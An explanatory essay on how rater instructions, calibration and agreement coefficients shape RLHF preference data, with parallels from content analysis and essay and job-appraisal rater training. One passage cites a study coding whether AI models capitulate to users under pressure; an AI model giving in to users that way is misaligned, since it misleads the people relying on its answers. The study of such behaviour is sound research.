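# How rater instructions and calibration shape the preference data behind reward models

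## From rated comparisons to a reward, and what agreement measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a user's prompt and an AI system's answer and outputs a single number, which is meant to be higher for answers people would judge better. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls it "an important technical and storytelling tool".

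The people who do the judging are called raters (or labelers or annotators), and their recorded choices are called preference data. The developer usually gives raters a written guideline, has them practise until their answers match those of its own staff, and tracks how often they agree with one another. These steps make the data more uniform. Whether they also make it a better record of what people prefer depends on what the developer wanted to record.

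### How a choice becomes a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. Raters compare or rank answers. If several people judged the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts, often by majority vote. The developer then trains the reward model on the result and uses that model to adjust the AI system. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the AI system directly on the same comparisons, so whatever is in that data still affects the system.

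A rater sees a prompt, two answers and a rating scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which Anthropic used in its early work. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the rater preferred. The rater only judged that answer better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

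To get from these bits to scores, developers mostly rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 88% if A's score is 2 higher and to 95% if it is 3 higher. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

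Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair with many votes, let p be the share of votes for A, d the gap r_A − r_B, and P the probability the formula gives that a rater chooses A. The training loss is −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P), and its slope with respect to d is P − p. The slope is zero when P equals p, which happens at d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 84% of the votes went to A, the learned gap is ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66.

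Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved the general version. If some set of scores can reproduce the voting shares on every pair, the best fit recovers those shares exactly. If none can, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, training finds the closest fit. Either way, it recovers nothing beyond the shares, because the comparisons contain no other information.

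The reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not the rater's identity or reasons, how strongly the rater felt, or the guideline the rater was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call everything that influences a judgement but never reaches the model "hidden context". They imagine an AI assistant for college applicants whose maker asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from well-off families and prefer other content. Because every vote counts equally, however much the voter cares, the trained assistant mentions the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who needed the money.

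Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, training on such votes ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer wins against the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, state that when people's preferences differ, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous choices.

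Rater instructions can be hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When a developer pools the two parts to train a reward model, the model gets no information about which question a given rater was answering.

### Where guidelines, calibration and checks come in

Before any rating begins, the guidelines settle which qualities count and which takes priority when they conflict. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the instructions "the spec that actually shapes the labels" and adds that people outside the lab don't normally see them. The instructions are long documents, full of corner cases, that the developer and data vendor agree on.

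The next step is calibration, which consists of practice rounds, feedback and discussion meant to make raters judge alike. (This is unrelated to calibration in statistics, which is how well stated probabilities match outcomes.) Lambert describes a typical contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The first weeks go to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

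The developer can also check the quality of votes while collecting them. It can mix in items its own staff have already answered and see whether raters match those answers, called gold labels. Or it can send one item to several raters and compute how often they agree. It may also drop raters who give too many unexpected answers. Each of these steps changes which votes reach the reward model, though this can't be seen from the votes themselves.

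Coyne argues that such checks suit some purposes and undermine others. If the raters are there to apply the developer's judgement to more cases than its staff have time for, their job is to match the gold labels, and the developer has good reason to overrule a rater who doesn't. Agreement is also a good sign when raters report on a matter of fact. But a developer may instead have recruited the raters as a sample of the public, or even as its representatives with some standing to decide. In that case the developer has no particular reason to expect them to agree, and agreement statistics are, in Coyne's words, "clearly out of place". The agreement figure therefore can't be interpreted until the developer has named its reward target, the thing the reward model is supposed to predict. That target might be users' own choices, or it might be compliance with a company policy, which is also legitimate.

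### Reliability, validity and the coefficients

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement would come out the same if someone repeated it with other raters or on another occasion. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, wrote for researchers who classify newspaper articles and broadcasts. They say that a test of reliability requires several observers who work independently from common instructions. Because the instructions stay fixed, a high reliability figure suggests that another group with the same guideline would return much the same data, but it doesn't show what a group with a different guideline would return. Statisticians can separate the variation due to raters from the variation due to the guideline if a study varies both.

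Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, which here means the preferences of a stated group or the content of a stated policy. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because if coders contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the coding scheme does not fit the material. They add that "achieving good agreement cannot ensure validity", since two witnesses to the same event can share a prejudice. This warning also applies to preference data, but the precondition applies less well because it assumes that each item has a right label, and two people who want different things from an answer can disagree without either being mistaken.

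The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, agreement on each item is the share of rater pairs that match. If four raters split three to one, three of the six pairs match, so agreement is 50%. But raters can also match by guessing. Two raters who choose between two labels by coin toss agree half the time on average, and chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common. In an example that Artstein and Poesio repeat, 95% of items belong to one category. Two coders who assign labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

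The kappa coefficients correct for this. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The result is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Versions differ in how they estimate chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, uses how often each rater chooses each label, while Fleiss' kappa, for any number of raters, pools everyone's labels. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two coders match on 70 of 100 items, and one uses a label 30% of the time and the other 40%. Cohen's method gives a chance agreement of 0.54 and a kappa of 0.348, while pooling the labels gives 0.545 and 0.341. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's version because its chance estimate falls, and kappa rises, when raters favor different labels. Artstein and Poesio agree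 that a pooled figure is the better test of reliability but note that the choice usually matters little in practice.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, or 1 − Do/De (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). It can handle missing ratings and any number of raters. It also lets the analyst count small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which can change the result substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how competitive a political challenger seemed. Treating the scale as ordered gave an alpha of 0.76, while treating the four points as unrelated categories gave 0.48. For plain two-way choices, this weighting makes no difference, and alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal.

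Suppose raters agree on 73% of two-way choices. If the software shuffles which answer appears first, raters pick the first and second answers about equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

### The customary cut-offs

A score of 0.46 is below the usual thresholds. Researchers commonly ask for a kappa or alpha of at least 0.8, and accept tentative conclusions from 0.667. When raters choose between two options that are picked equally often, these thresholds correspond to raw agreement of 90% and 83%.

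Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace these reliability thresholds to a remark that Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, where researchers look for correlations between hand-coded variables. He observed that correlations tended to be insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. Computational linguists adopted the rule in the 1990s for a different purpose, training classifiers. Other sources set different standards. A scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, popular in medicine, labels anything from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", while a 2002 textbook on content analysis found that only 0.9 would satisfy everybody. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Hayes and Krippendorff tie it to the research problem. Their newspaper example shows how much the choice matters, since the probability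 that the true alpha fell below the minimum was about 1% for a minimum of 0.7 and 95% for a minimum of 0.8.

Reidsma and Carletta used simulations to demonstrate a further reason for doubt in machine learning. They generated items with known true labels, corrupted the labels as human coders might, and trained a neural network on the corrupted version. When the simulated coders made random errors, the network still predicted the true labels well, even where kappa was very low. When the coders overused one label, the network learned the overuse, and its measured performance was too high because the test labels had the same flaw. Where the underlying relationship was weak, this could happen with kappa above 0.8. The effect on a model therefore depends on whether the coders' deviations form a pattern, which a single overall coefficient does not show. A rule that every rater has absorbed produces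 a very regular pattern, which a model is likely to learn.

### One pair of answers, three datasets

A small worked example brings the pieces together. The percentages are invented; the arithmetic holds whatever the topic.

(a) Raters can be noisy. Suppose a prompt asks for a calculation, and answer A is right while answer B contains a slip that a hurried reader overlooks about one time in six. Everyone would prefer A on careful reading, and each rater picks it with probability 0.84. Two raters agree when both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. The learned reward gap is 1.66 in favour of A.

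(b) The public is divided. A prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Answer A is long and detailed, and answer B is a few sentences. Of the people who might use the system, 84% want the long answer and 16% the short one, and nobody misreads anything. Two people drawn at random agree 73% of the time. The learned gap is again 1.66.

**(c) A taught rule.** The necklace question and the public are the same as in (b), but the developer has written a guideline to prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, and has trained the raters to apply it. They do so 95% of the time. Agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and the label now favors B.

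| | (a) Noisy raters | (b) Divided public | (c) Taught rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 84% | 84% | 5% |
| Agreement between two raters | 73% | 73% | about 90% |
| Kappa, balanced labels | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Learned gap, r_A − r_B | 1.66 | 1.66 | −2.94 |
| Same rater asked twice gives same answer | 73% | 100% | about 90%, if lapses are momentary |

Only the dataset with the taught rule clears the 0.8 floor, with a coefficient of 0.81, but it reverses the preference of 84% of the public, and with a larger gap than the honest data gave. The coefficient is the same whatever the developer's target was. If the target was the developer's own policy on length, the dataset is a success, because the raters learned the policy and the reward model will apply it. If the target was what users would choose, the developer has an imposed target, meaning that raters agree because someone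 taught them a rule and would not agree under other reasonable instructions.

For balanced two-way choices to reach the 0.8 floor, about 95% of raters must choose the same side of a typical pair. More care cannot bring the necklace question to that level under an open instruction, because the raters were already careful. A developer who insists on 0.8 has to change the raters, change the items, or give the raters a rule.

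Adding more raters does not help distinguish the noisy raters from the divided public. For any number of raters, the number who choose A follows the same probability distribution in both cases, centred on 84% of the total. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved the general result that anonymous two-way choices determine the share who choose A but not whether the dissent is error or a stable difference between people, so no statistical test on such data can reliably separate the two.

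Combining votes makes the confusion harmful. With a majority vote among three raters per pair, the label is A 93% of the time, and with five raters, 97%. The learned gap grows from 1.66 with one rater to 2.61 with three and 3.42 with five. This helps with the calculation, because the raters' errors mostly cancel out, but for the necklaces it largely removes the preferences of one person in six from the data.

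Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the noisy raters from the divided public. A noisy rater errs independently each time, so the two answers match 73% of the time, as often as the answers of two different people. In the divided public, each person makes the same choice both times. Saravanan and colleagues measure the persistent part of the disagreement by subtracting the rate at which raters disagree with themselves from the rate at which different raters disagree. The result is 0.27 − 0.27 = 0 for the noisy raters and 0.27 − 0 = 0.27 for the divided public. All of the public's disagreement is therefore valid, meaning that it recurs on repetition and reflects what people really want.

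The method's proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first apart from the rater's stable leanings, so if a rater remembers the earlier answer and repeats it, random error will look like a stable preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to fit the theory. People also waver more than the example allows. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) mentions an annotator who scored a correct factual explanation at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. A forced choice also hides indifference. The same 84% would arise if 68% of people wanted the long answer and the remaining 32% did not care and chose at random. Repeat answers would then match 84% of the time, but other mixtures of error and disagreement could also produce that figure, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend also letting raters decline to choose.

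Real preference data seems closer to the case of the divided public. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several raters per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, with low weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. After reading samples of the disputed pairs, they concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste and that over 75% involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. This evidence is indirect, since they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters again, and they also found errors in 14% to 24% of the cases. Their result for reward models is firmer. Standard models gave disputed pairs score gaps much like those of pairs on which everyone agreed, even when trained on every individual vote.

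Showing raters the same pair again does not reveal the taught rule. If the 5% of lapses are momentary, raters in (c) agree with themselves and with each other about 90% of the time. They have no persistent disagreement, and the data look the same as they would in (a) if the raters were more careful and B were the better answer. Saravanan and colleagues warn that even persistent disagreement may come from raters following different rubrics rather than holding different values. When everyone follows the same rubric, there is no such difference to measure. To find out what the rule did, the developer has to show the same pair to comparable raters who have not learned it.

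## Training coders to agree in content analysis

In content analysis, people called coders sort texts, images or recordings into categories so that researchers can count what the material contains. Coders follow a written guideline called a codebook. Communication scholars use the method to study news coverage, and health researchers use it to study social media posts. As in preference rating, researchers train coders to apply the same instructions to many items and report how often the coders agree. Content analysts have studied how instructions and training affect agreement since at least the 1950s.

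### From a draft codebook to the main coding

A codebook starts as a draft with category names and definitions, and researchers then add more guidance for coders. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, mention interpretation rules, a perspective from which coders should read, background knowledge, and lists of signs in a text that justify a category. Researchers develop much of this guidance by trial and error. In the textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability*, the researcher brings in a second coder, computes their agreement, examines the disagreements, revises the procedure, and repeats these steps until agreement is adequate. Researchers usually then test reliability on fresh material before starting the main coding.

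This loop ends when agreement is high enough, whether a revision raised it by clarifying a muddled definition or by telling everybody to pick the first category when in doubt.

*The Digital Information Environment of Lung Cancer and Lung Cancer Screening*, a protocol for a study of social media posts, shows how much training a current project may plan. Coders spend two hours on the clinical background and two on the codebook. They then spend four hours coding and discussing 20 posts as a group, while the team refines the codebook. Next, each coder codes 50 posts alone and must reach 0.70 in every category group on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient. Those who fall short get more training on their weak categories.

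Checks continue during the main coding. After every 100 posts, the other coder recodes a random tenth of them, and the coders meet again if the agreement coefficient has dropped by more than 0.10. This catches a coder who drifts away from the other. If both drift in the same direction, perhaps because they have discussed the same hard posts, the coefficient doesn't drop and the check misses the change.

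Other projects train coders to match one person. In *Directly Observing and Characterizing Adolescents' Self-Generated Social Media Posts*, a supervisor writes an answer key for 24 posts and reviews each new coder's answers with them post by post. Coders who reach 80% agreement with the supervisor may start collecting data.

The evidence that longer instructions help is mixed. Niemann-Lenz, Dittrich and Scheper (2023), in *Coding quality in manual content analysis*, cite a 1989 study in which more detailed category descriptions improved agreement and a 1953 study in which they did not, especially for complex content. One explanation they report is that coders given a long codebook take shortcuts and stop consulting it.

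### Krippendorff's conditions

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the statistics in a text-coding program, distinguishes three kinds of reliability:

- Stability is the extent to which one coder gives the same answers when coding the same documents again.
- Replicability is the extent to which different coders, working independently from the same instructions, produce the same data.
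- Accuracy is the extent to which the coding matches a trusted standard.

Researchers usually test for replicability because accuracy, though the strongest evidence, requires a trusted standard. Such a standard rarely exists, and a researcher who had one for all the material wouldn't need coders. Stability is the weakest evidence, since a coder can misread a category the same way twice.

Preference projects measure raters' accuracy against the developer's gold labels. The necklace raters from the previous section, who had learned to prefer the shorter answer, would score well even on accuracy, because the developer made both the rule and the gold labels.

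Agreement between coders supports a claim of replicability only under certain conditions. Krippendorff requires coders to work without communicating about the task and to rely on identical written instructions, "and only these". Coders must have qualifications common enough that the researcher can freely replace them. If they were trained beforehand or came to share understandings during the project's development, the researchers must be able to describe that training and those understandings well enough for someone elsewhere to reproduce them.

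He also names practices that produce "deceptively higher" agreement. They include hiring close acquaintances or people with an interest in the result, training coders thoroughly without documenting it, letting coders discuss how to read the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus. In each case, the coders share something that a new team with the same codebook would lack. If two coders talk over a difficult post and then both enter the same code, the dataset contains one joint judgement recorded twice. Discussion can still help researchers find a gap in the codebook, as long as they write down the solution and test it on new material with coders who took no part in the discussion.

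By these conditions, the lung cancer team's solo test on 50 posts is better evidence than its group session, though the coders take the test just after spending four hours discussing examples. OpenAI also departed from the conditions, because its labelers shared a chat room and discussed comparisons with researchers.

*Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* distinguishes external reliability from internal reliability, where only the team that created and revised the codebook can replicate the coding. Some researchers knowingly aim only for internal reliability, which is reasonable when the same few people will code everything. However, it is a weak basis for claims about how other people would read the material.

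### Rules that never reach the codebook

Bernts and Hak (1993) studied transcripts of conversations between a researcher and two coders who were learning to code answers to open-ended survey questions, and presented five selections. In these conversations, the coders picked up practical rules that were independent of the coding instructions. Bernts and Hak concluded that the coders agreed partly because they had been socialized into a small group's habits, whereas the usual explanation is that training helps coders understand the codebook. They argued that the apparent success of coder training may therefore be a "training artifact".

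Suppose, for example, that a survey asks people what being healthy means to them, and one person answers "I can go to work every day". The codebook has a category for physical fitness and another for meeting one's obligations, but no rule for choosing between them in this case. When a coder asks, the researcher replies that answers about work go under obligations. Both coders agree, but nobody writes the rule down.

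Suppose 20 of 100 answers mention work. Before this exchange, the coders agree on 90% of the other 80 answers but on only half of the 20, so they agree on 82% overall. Afterwards they agree on all 20, which raises overall agreement to 92%. A new pair of coders using the same codebook would agree on only 82%. The exchange also changes the finding, because all 20 answers are now coded as being about obligations, while untrained coders would have coded about ten that way. A reader could not detect either change from the codebook or the coefficient.

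Bernts and Hak's study draws on only five passages from one researcher's conversations with two coders. These can show that unwritten rules enter training, but not how often this happens or how much agreement it adds. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group that received the codebook without the conversations. Niemann-Lenz and colleagues repeat the concern from a textbook by Krippendorff, a respected scholar, but add no new measurements.

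Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021) later tested training and codebooks separately and together in experiments on coding civility, reported in *Better Crowdcoding*. This design can distinguish the effects of the two. Niemann-Lenz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that online workers can code even a subtle concept satisfactorily when they get an illustrative codebook and practice exercises. Satisfactory coding can still rely on unwritten rules if a trainer supplies them.

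*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared two sets of written instructions using the same coders. Six language models coded 198 transcripts of conversations in which a user put pressure on an AI system. Their kappa with the author's own labels was between 0.84 and 0.91 with the study's codebook, and between 0.68 and 0.81 with a simpler set of rules the author had written earlier. None of the codebook's examples came from these transcripts. Written instructions can therefore convey much of one person's way of coding without informal conversation, which makes the process easier to document and repeat. However, the models were matching the author's reading, and someone else's codebook might have led them just as reliably to a different one. The project's human coders, two student assistants, each also spent about 45 minutes going over a worked example with the author.

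At the other extreme, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used three human coders who got no training, pilot round or reconciliation. Their alphas were often low, and the paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably have agreed more. But the alphas were low partly because some categories were rare. In four of the studies it replicated, fewer than 14% of the texts belonged to the category of interest, and alpha was below 0.45 although the coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts. The untrained coders also didn't systematically disagree with the original annotators or with subject specialists more than they disagreed with one another. So a low alpha among untrained coders doesn't show that training would have brought them closer to the truth.

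### When the text supports more than one code

Baden and colleagues object to the training's goal as well as its methods. The standard coefficients treat every disagreement as an error, on the assumption that each text has exactly one correct code. When agreement is low, researchers narrow the instructions until coders converge. Baden and colleagues argue that for some texts this means "buying reliability at the cost of validity", because careful coders disagree about them for good reasons. They call this valid disagreement and describe three sources of it, mostly with examples from their own projects.

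Ambiguity arises when a text contains too little information. During the 2020 US election campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" A coder recording the predicted winner can read the first half as a prediction or the question at the end as doubt. In a study of conspiracy theories in readers' comments, only a tiny fraction of posts referred to one unambiguously. Many commenters hinted, and a hint counts only if the coder assumes the writer had a particular theory in mind. Researchers could tell coders to read like a suspicious person or like a mainstream reader. Either instruction would raise agreement, but the two would produce different counts of conspiracy theories.

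A polysemous text has several meanings at once. Baden and colleagues describe a video in which Palestinian protesters hold a sign saying "We cannot breathe since 1948", which recalls the last words of George Floyd, a Black American murdered by a police officer in 2020. Coders can easily agree that the video criticizes Israel, but it is harder to decide whether it also criticizes the United States. If the codebook allows only the most prominent target, the coding leaves out the parallel the protesters were drawing. Letting coders select every category that applies helps, but still misses a meaning that exists only in their combination.

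The third source, interchangeability, comes from the categories. The politician Stacey Abrams wrote that Trump "will likely not win". A coder who must record the outcome and its probability separately can correctly enter either a likely defeat or an unlikely win. The team added a rule to attach the "not" to the probability. This made coding consistent, but two tweets with the same prediction could then receive different codes because of their wording.

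One sentence can combine all three. The economist Paul Krugman predicted that it would be "almost impossible for Trump to win reelection legitimately". If "legitimately" rules out objectionable but legal tactics, such as intimidating voters, a Trump win remains remotely possible. If it rules out only fraud or violence, a legal win is very unlikely. Coders can instead record each reading as a statement about Trump's defeat. They can also code a win by illegitimate means, which the word brings up but to which Krugman gave no probability. Baden and colleagues count at least five valid codings in just two variables.

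The accusation of lost validity seems strongest for ambiguity and polysemy. A tie-breaking rule for ambiguous texts changes the result, whereas an analyst can merge interchangeable codes such as "likely defeat" and "unlikely win" after coding and lose very little. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to disagreement, offers a recent example. Three outside annotators coded conversations, using "principled" and "capitulation" (giving in to the user) as codes for one variable. In a pilot on 30 conversations, agreement on this variable was below the study's threshold of 0.7. The researchers then required a verbatim quotation for every "principled" code, made "capitulation" the default when the basis was unclear, and added a category for mixed cases that leaned towards capitulation. Kappa rose above the threshold, to 0.74 for one AI model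 and 0.72 for the other.

A default rule for unclear cases can raise agreement and change the results even if coders read every response the same way as before. Suppose two coders classify 100 responses, of which 40 are clearly principled, 30 are clearly capitulation and 30 are unclear. If each coder classifies the unclear ones at random, they will agree on about 85 responses and each report about 55 as principled. If they both count every unclear case as capitulation, they will agree on all 100 and report 40 as principled, which turns a majority into a minority.

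The researchers committed to a revision procedure before the pilot, fixed the new rules before computing any results on the full set, published the first round of coding, and warned that the revised scheme was more conservative about "principled" codes. Readers can therefore take a "principled" code to mean that the annotator found clear evidence, and any other code to mean that they did not. This is a good measurement as long as readers don't treat the remaining cases as proven capitulation.

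Content analysts can also avoid the difficulty by choosing categories that need little interpretation. In the study by Niemann-Lenz and colleagues, students and online workers coded 300 German tweets about abortion. In both groups, validity was adequate for manifest categories, which coders can read directly from the text, and inadequate for latent ones, which they must infer. The type of category mattered much more than the coders' personality or background. Low validity on latent categories may mean that coders misread the tweets, but when validity is judged against an expert's reading, it may also mean that the tweets support a reading other than the expert's. *Taming our wild data* (van Enschot, Degand and colleagues, 2024) recommends precise definitions and smaller coding steps for such material, and describes reliability and validity as sometimes in tension.

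### Why researchers still insist on replication

The standard argument for replication is that without it, nobody can tell a finding from a coder's quirk. Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether data are "irreproducible human idiosyncracies" or reflect properties of the material that others could agree on. If a second team gets different codes from the same texts and instructions, a critic has no reason to believe the first team over the second. Calling the difference "valid" does not help, because any careless team could do the same. Krippendorff adds that with perfectly replicable data, analysts can use the instructions in reverse to work out from a code what the text was like, which they cannot do if the code depended on who assigned it.

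Baden and colleagues accept most of this. They do not want to excuse all disagreement, and they claim that valid disagreement is replicable because the same texts repeatedly divide coders, whoever the coders are. Krippendorff's approach requires the individual code to be the same each time, but Baden and colleagues would also accept a stable split, in which a text that divides one group of coders 60 to 40 divides the next group in about the same way.

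Measuring how coders split over a category takes many coders. If 60% of all possible coders would choose the category, the share in a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and it takes 50 coders to reduce this to 7. As a compromise, Baden and colleagues suggest having two coders read most texts and many coders read a smaller sample. They also propose having groups with different backgrounds code the same material, and subtracting valid disagreement from total disagreement before computing reliability.

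Baden and colleagues' statistical sign of valid disagreement is that the text predicts where coders will differ, but a hard text does that too. The calculation with a slip that one reader in six overlooks would divide every new group of raters in roughly the same proportions, and the minority would be wrong each time. Baden and colleagues also recommend reading the disputed cases to see whether each answer is defensible. This step is necessary because researchers could otherwise raise their coefficient by reclassifying errors as valid disagreement.

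In preference data, raters can also disagree because audiences differ. Baden and colleagues explicitly exclude this source of disagreement and locate valid disagreement in the text, because content analysis is supposed to describe the material. A developer who wants to know what users would choose is studying the audience, so individual raters need not agree, but the proportion who choose each answer should replicate in a new sample from the same population. If the developer instead wants raters to apply a policy, the standard reply applies in full.

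### A checklist for any rating project

Krippendorff wrote his conditions for the coding of texts, but they work as questions about any project that reports agreement between raters:

- Did the raters judge the same items separately, without discussing them?
- Did they all work from the same written guideline, with no further advice from staff or from each other?
- Could another team read the records and repeat the training, including anything raters learned while helping to develop the guideline?
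- Could the project replace its raters with others who are easy to find, and do they represent the people who will rely on the data?
- Did the project choose raters without close ties to one another or an interest in the result?
- Are the items in the agreement test as varied as those in the whole dataset?
- Did the project compute agreement before anyone settled the disputed cases?

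## Training essay markers and job appraisers, tested against known scores

Content analysts rarely have a trusted standard to check their coders against, so most of their studies can only show whether training makes coders agree. Psychologists who study job appraisal created a standard by filming people at work and having experts score the films. They then measured how close other raters came to the experts' scores, so they could test whether training makes ratings more accurate as well as more alike. Studies of essay marking usually lack such scores, but one recorded in detail how untrained readers judge essays.

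### What readers value before anyone trains them

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen, using nine possible grades and no common standard. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a single unusual reader can add another grade to a paper's list. The median correlation between two readers is a fairer measure, and it was still low, at 0.31.

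Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to group readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought". One school cared most about ideas. The others put more weight on organization, wording, correct grammar and spelling, or personal style. The schools did not simply follow profession, since readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

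More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to a single reader, but that share includes both mistakes and personal taste. The five schools are better evidence of valid disagreement, because random mistakes would not lead the same readers to grade alike across 300 papers.

A low correlation between individuals is compatible with a very stable average. If r is the typical correlation between two readers, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average grade from k readers:

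reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r at 0.31, the average score from ten readers has a reliability of 0.82, and the average from 53 readers has a reliability of 0.96. A second panel of 53 similar people would therefore rank the papers in nearly the same order, even though any two readers would often disagree. A developer who wants the average taste of a population can measure it reliably with enough untrained readers. However, the average hides the five schools, and it doesn't help a student whose exam only one or two people will read.

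### Charney's objection, and what training changes

Testing programmes mostly chose training over large panels. In holistic scoring, markers practise on sample essays that the organizers have already marked, then read each essay quickly and give it one overall mark. Charney criticized this method in an influential 1984 article. Markers disagree when left to themselves, so the organizers replace their individual criteria with a common set, supervise them and keep them reading fast. Markers can then agree most easily by relying on things anyone notices at once, such as length, handwriting or spelling, so high agreement might show only that they share a superficial standard. *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process* (Gardiner, 2004) describes a similar problem, that first impressions settle the mark before the marker has read the essay thoroughly.

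Like Bernts and Hak's "training artifact", this is a possible explanation of high agreement that needs to be tested. Researchers could give trained and untrained readers essays that are long and neat but badly argued, and essays that are short and untidy but well argued. If training made length and neatness count for more, Charney would be right. A testing programme could still reply that with a correlation of 0.31, a student's mark depends heavily on who reads the essay, and that even an imperfect common standard treats students more equally.

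Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied how training changes the marks raters give. Before and after training, eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters scored overlapping sets drawn from 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language. The essays came from an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. A statistical model separately estimated each rater's severity (how low their marks tend to be for essays of a given quality) and how consistently they applied it.

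Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards the gap between the two groups was smaller and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concluded that training does more to make each rater predictable than to make raters give identical scores. All sixteen raters took the training, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The finding that differences in severity remain is better supported, because Eckes cites other studies that found them after training, and one in which they persisted for three years.

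A difference in severity between raters may not matter for preference data, because it cancels out when the same rater judges both answers. If a lenient rater gives answers A and B scores of 7 and 5, and a harsh rater gives them 4 and 2, both prefer A. But if the developer has the harsh rater score A and the lenient rater score B, B wins by 5 to 4. Severity about one quality does not cancel out, even when the same rater judges both answers. A rater who marks down every long answer will prefer different answers from a rater who doesn't, much as Diederich's schools preferred different essays.

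### Fewer rating errors without better ratings

Supervisors often give nearly every employee a high score (leniency), or give an employee much the same score on every quality, as if scoring from one general impression (halo). Rater error training tries to remove these suspicious patterns. According to Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, trainers define the common biases and use numerical examples to show how they distort an appraisal. Some also have raters discuss how to avoid them.

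Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that this training reduced leniency and halo but also made ratings less accurate. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008) cites this result as a reason researchers looked for alternatives. The usual explanation is that raters learned a habit of giving lower, more spread-out scores, whether or not the employee's work justified them.

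An invented example shows how this can happen. Experts give four employees in a strong team scores of 6, 6, 5 and 7 out of 7. An untrained supervisor gives them 6, 6, 6 and 7, which is wrong by 0.25 points on average. After a course on leniency, the supervisor worries about giving so many high scores and gives 4, 5, 3 and 6. The average has fallen from 6.25 to 4.5 and the scores are more varied, so both signs of "error" have improved. But the supervisor is now wrong by 1.5 points on average.

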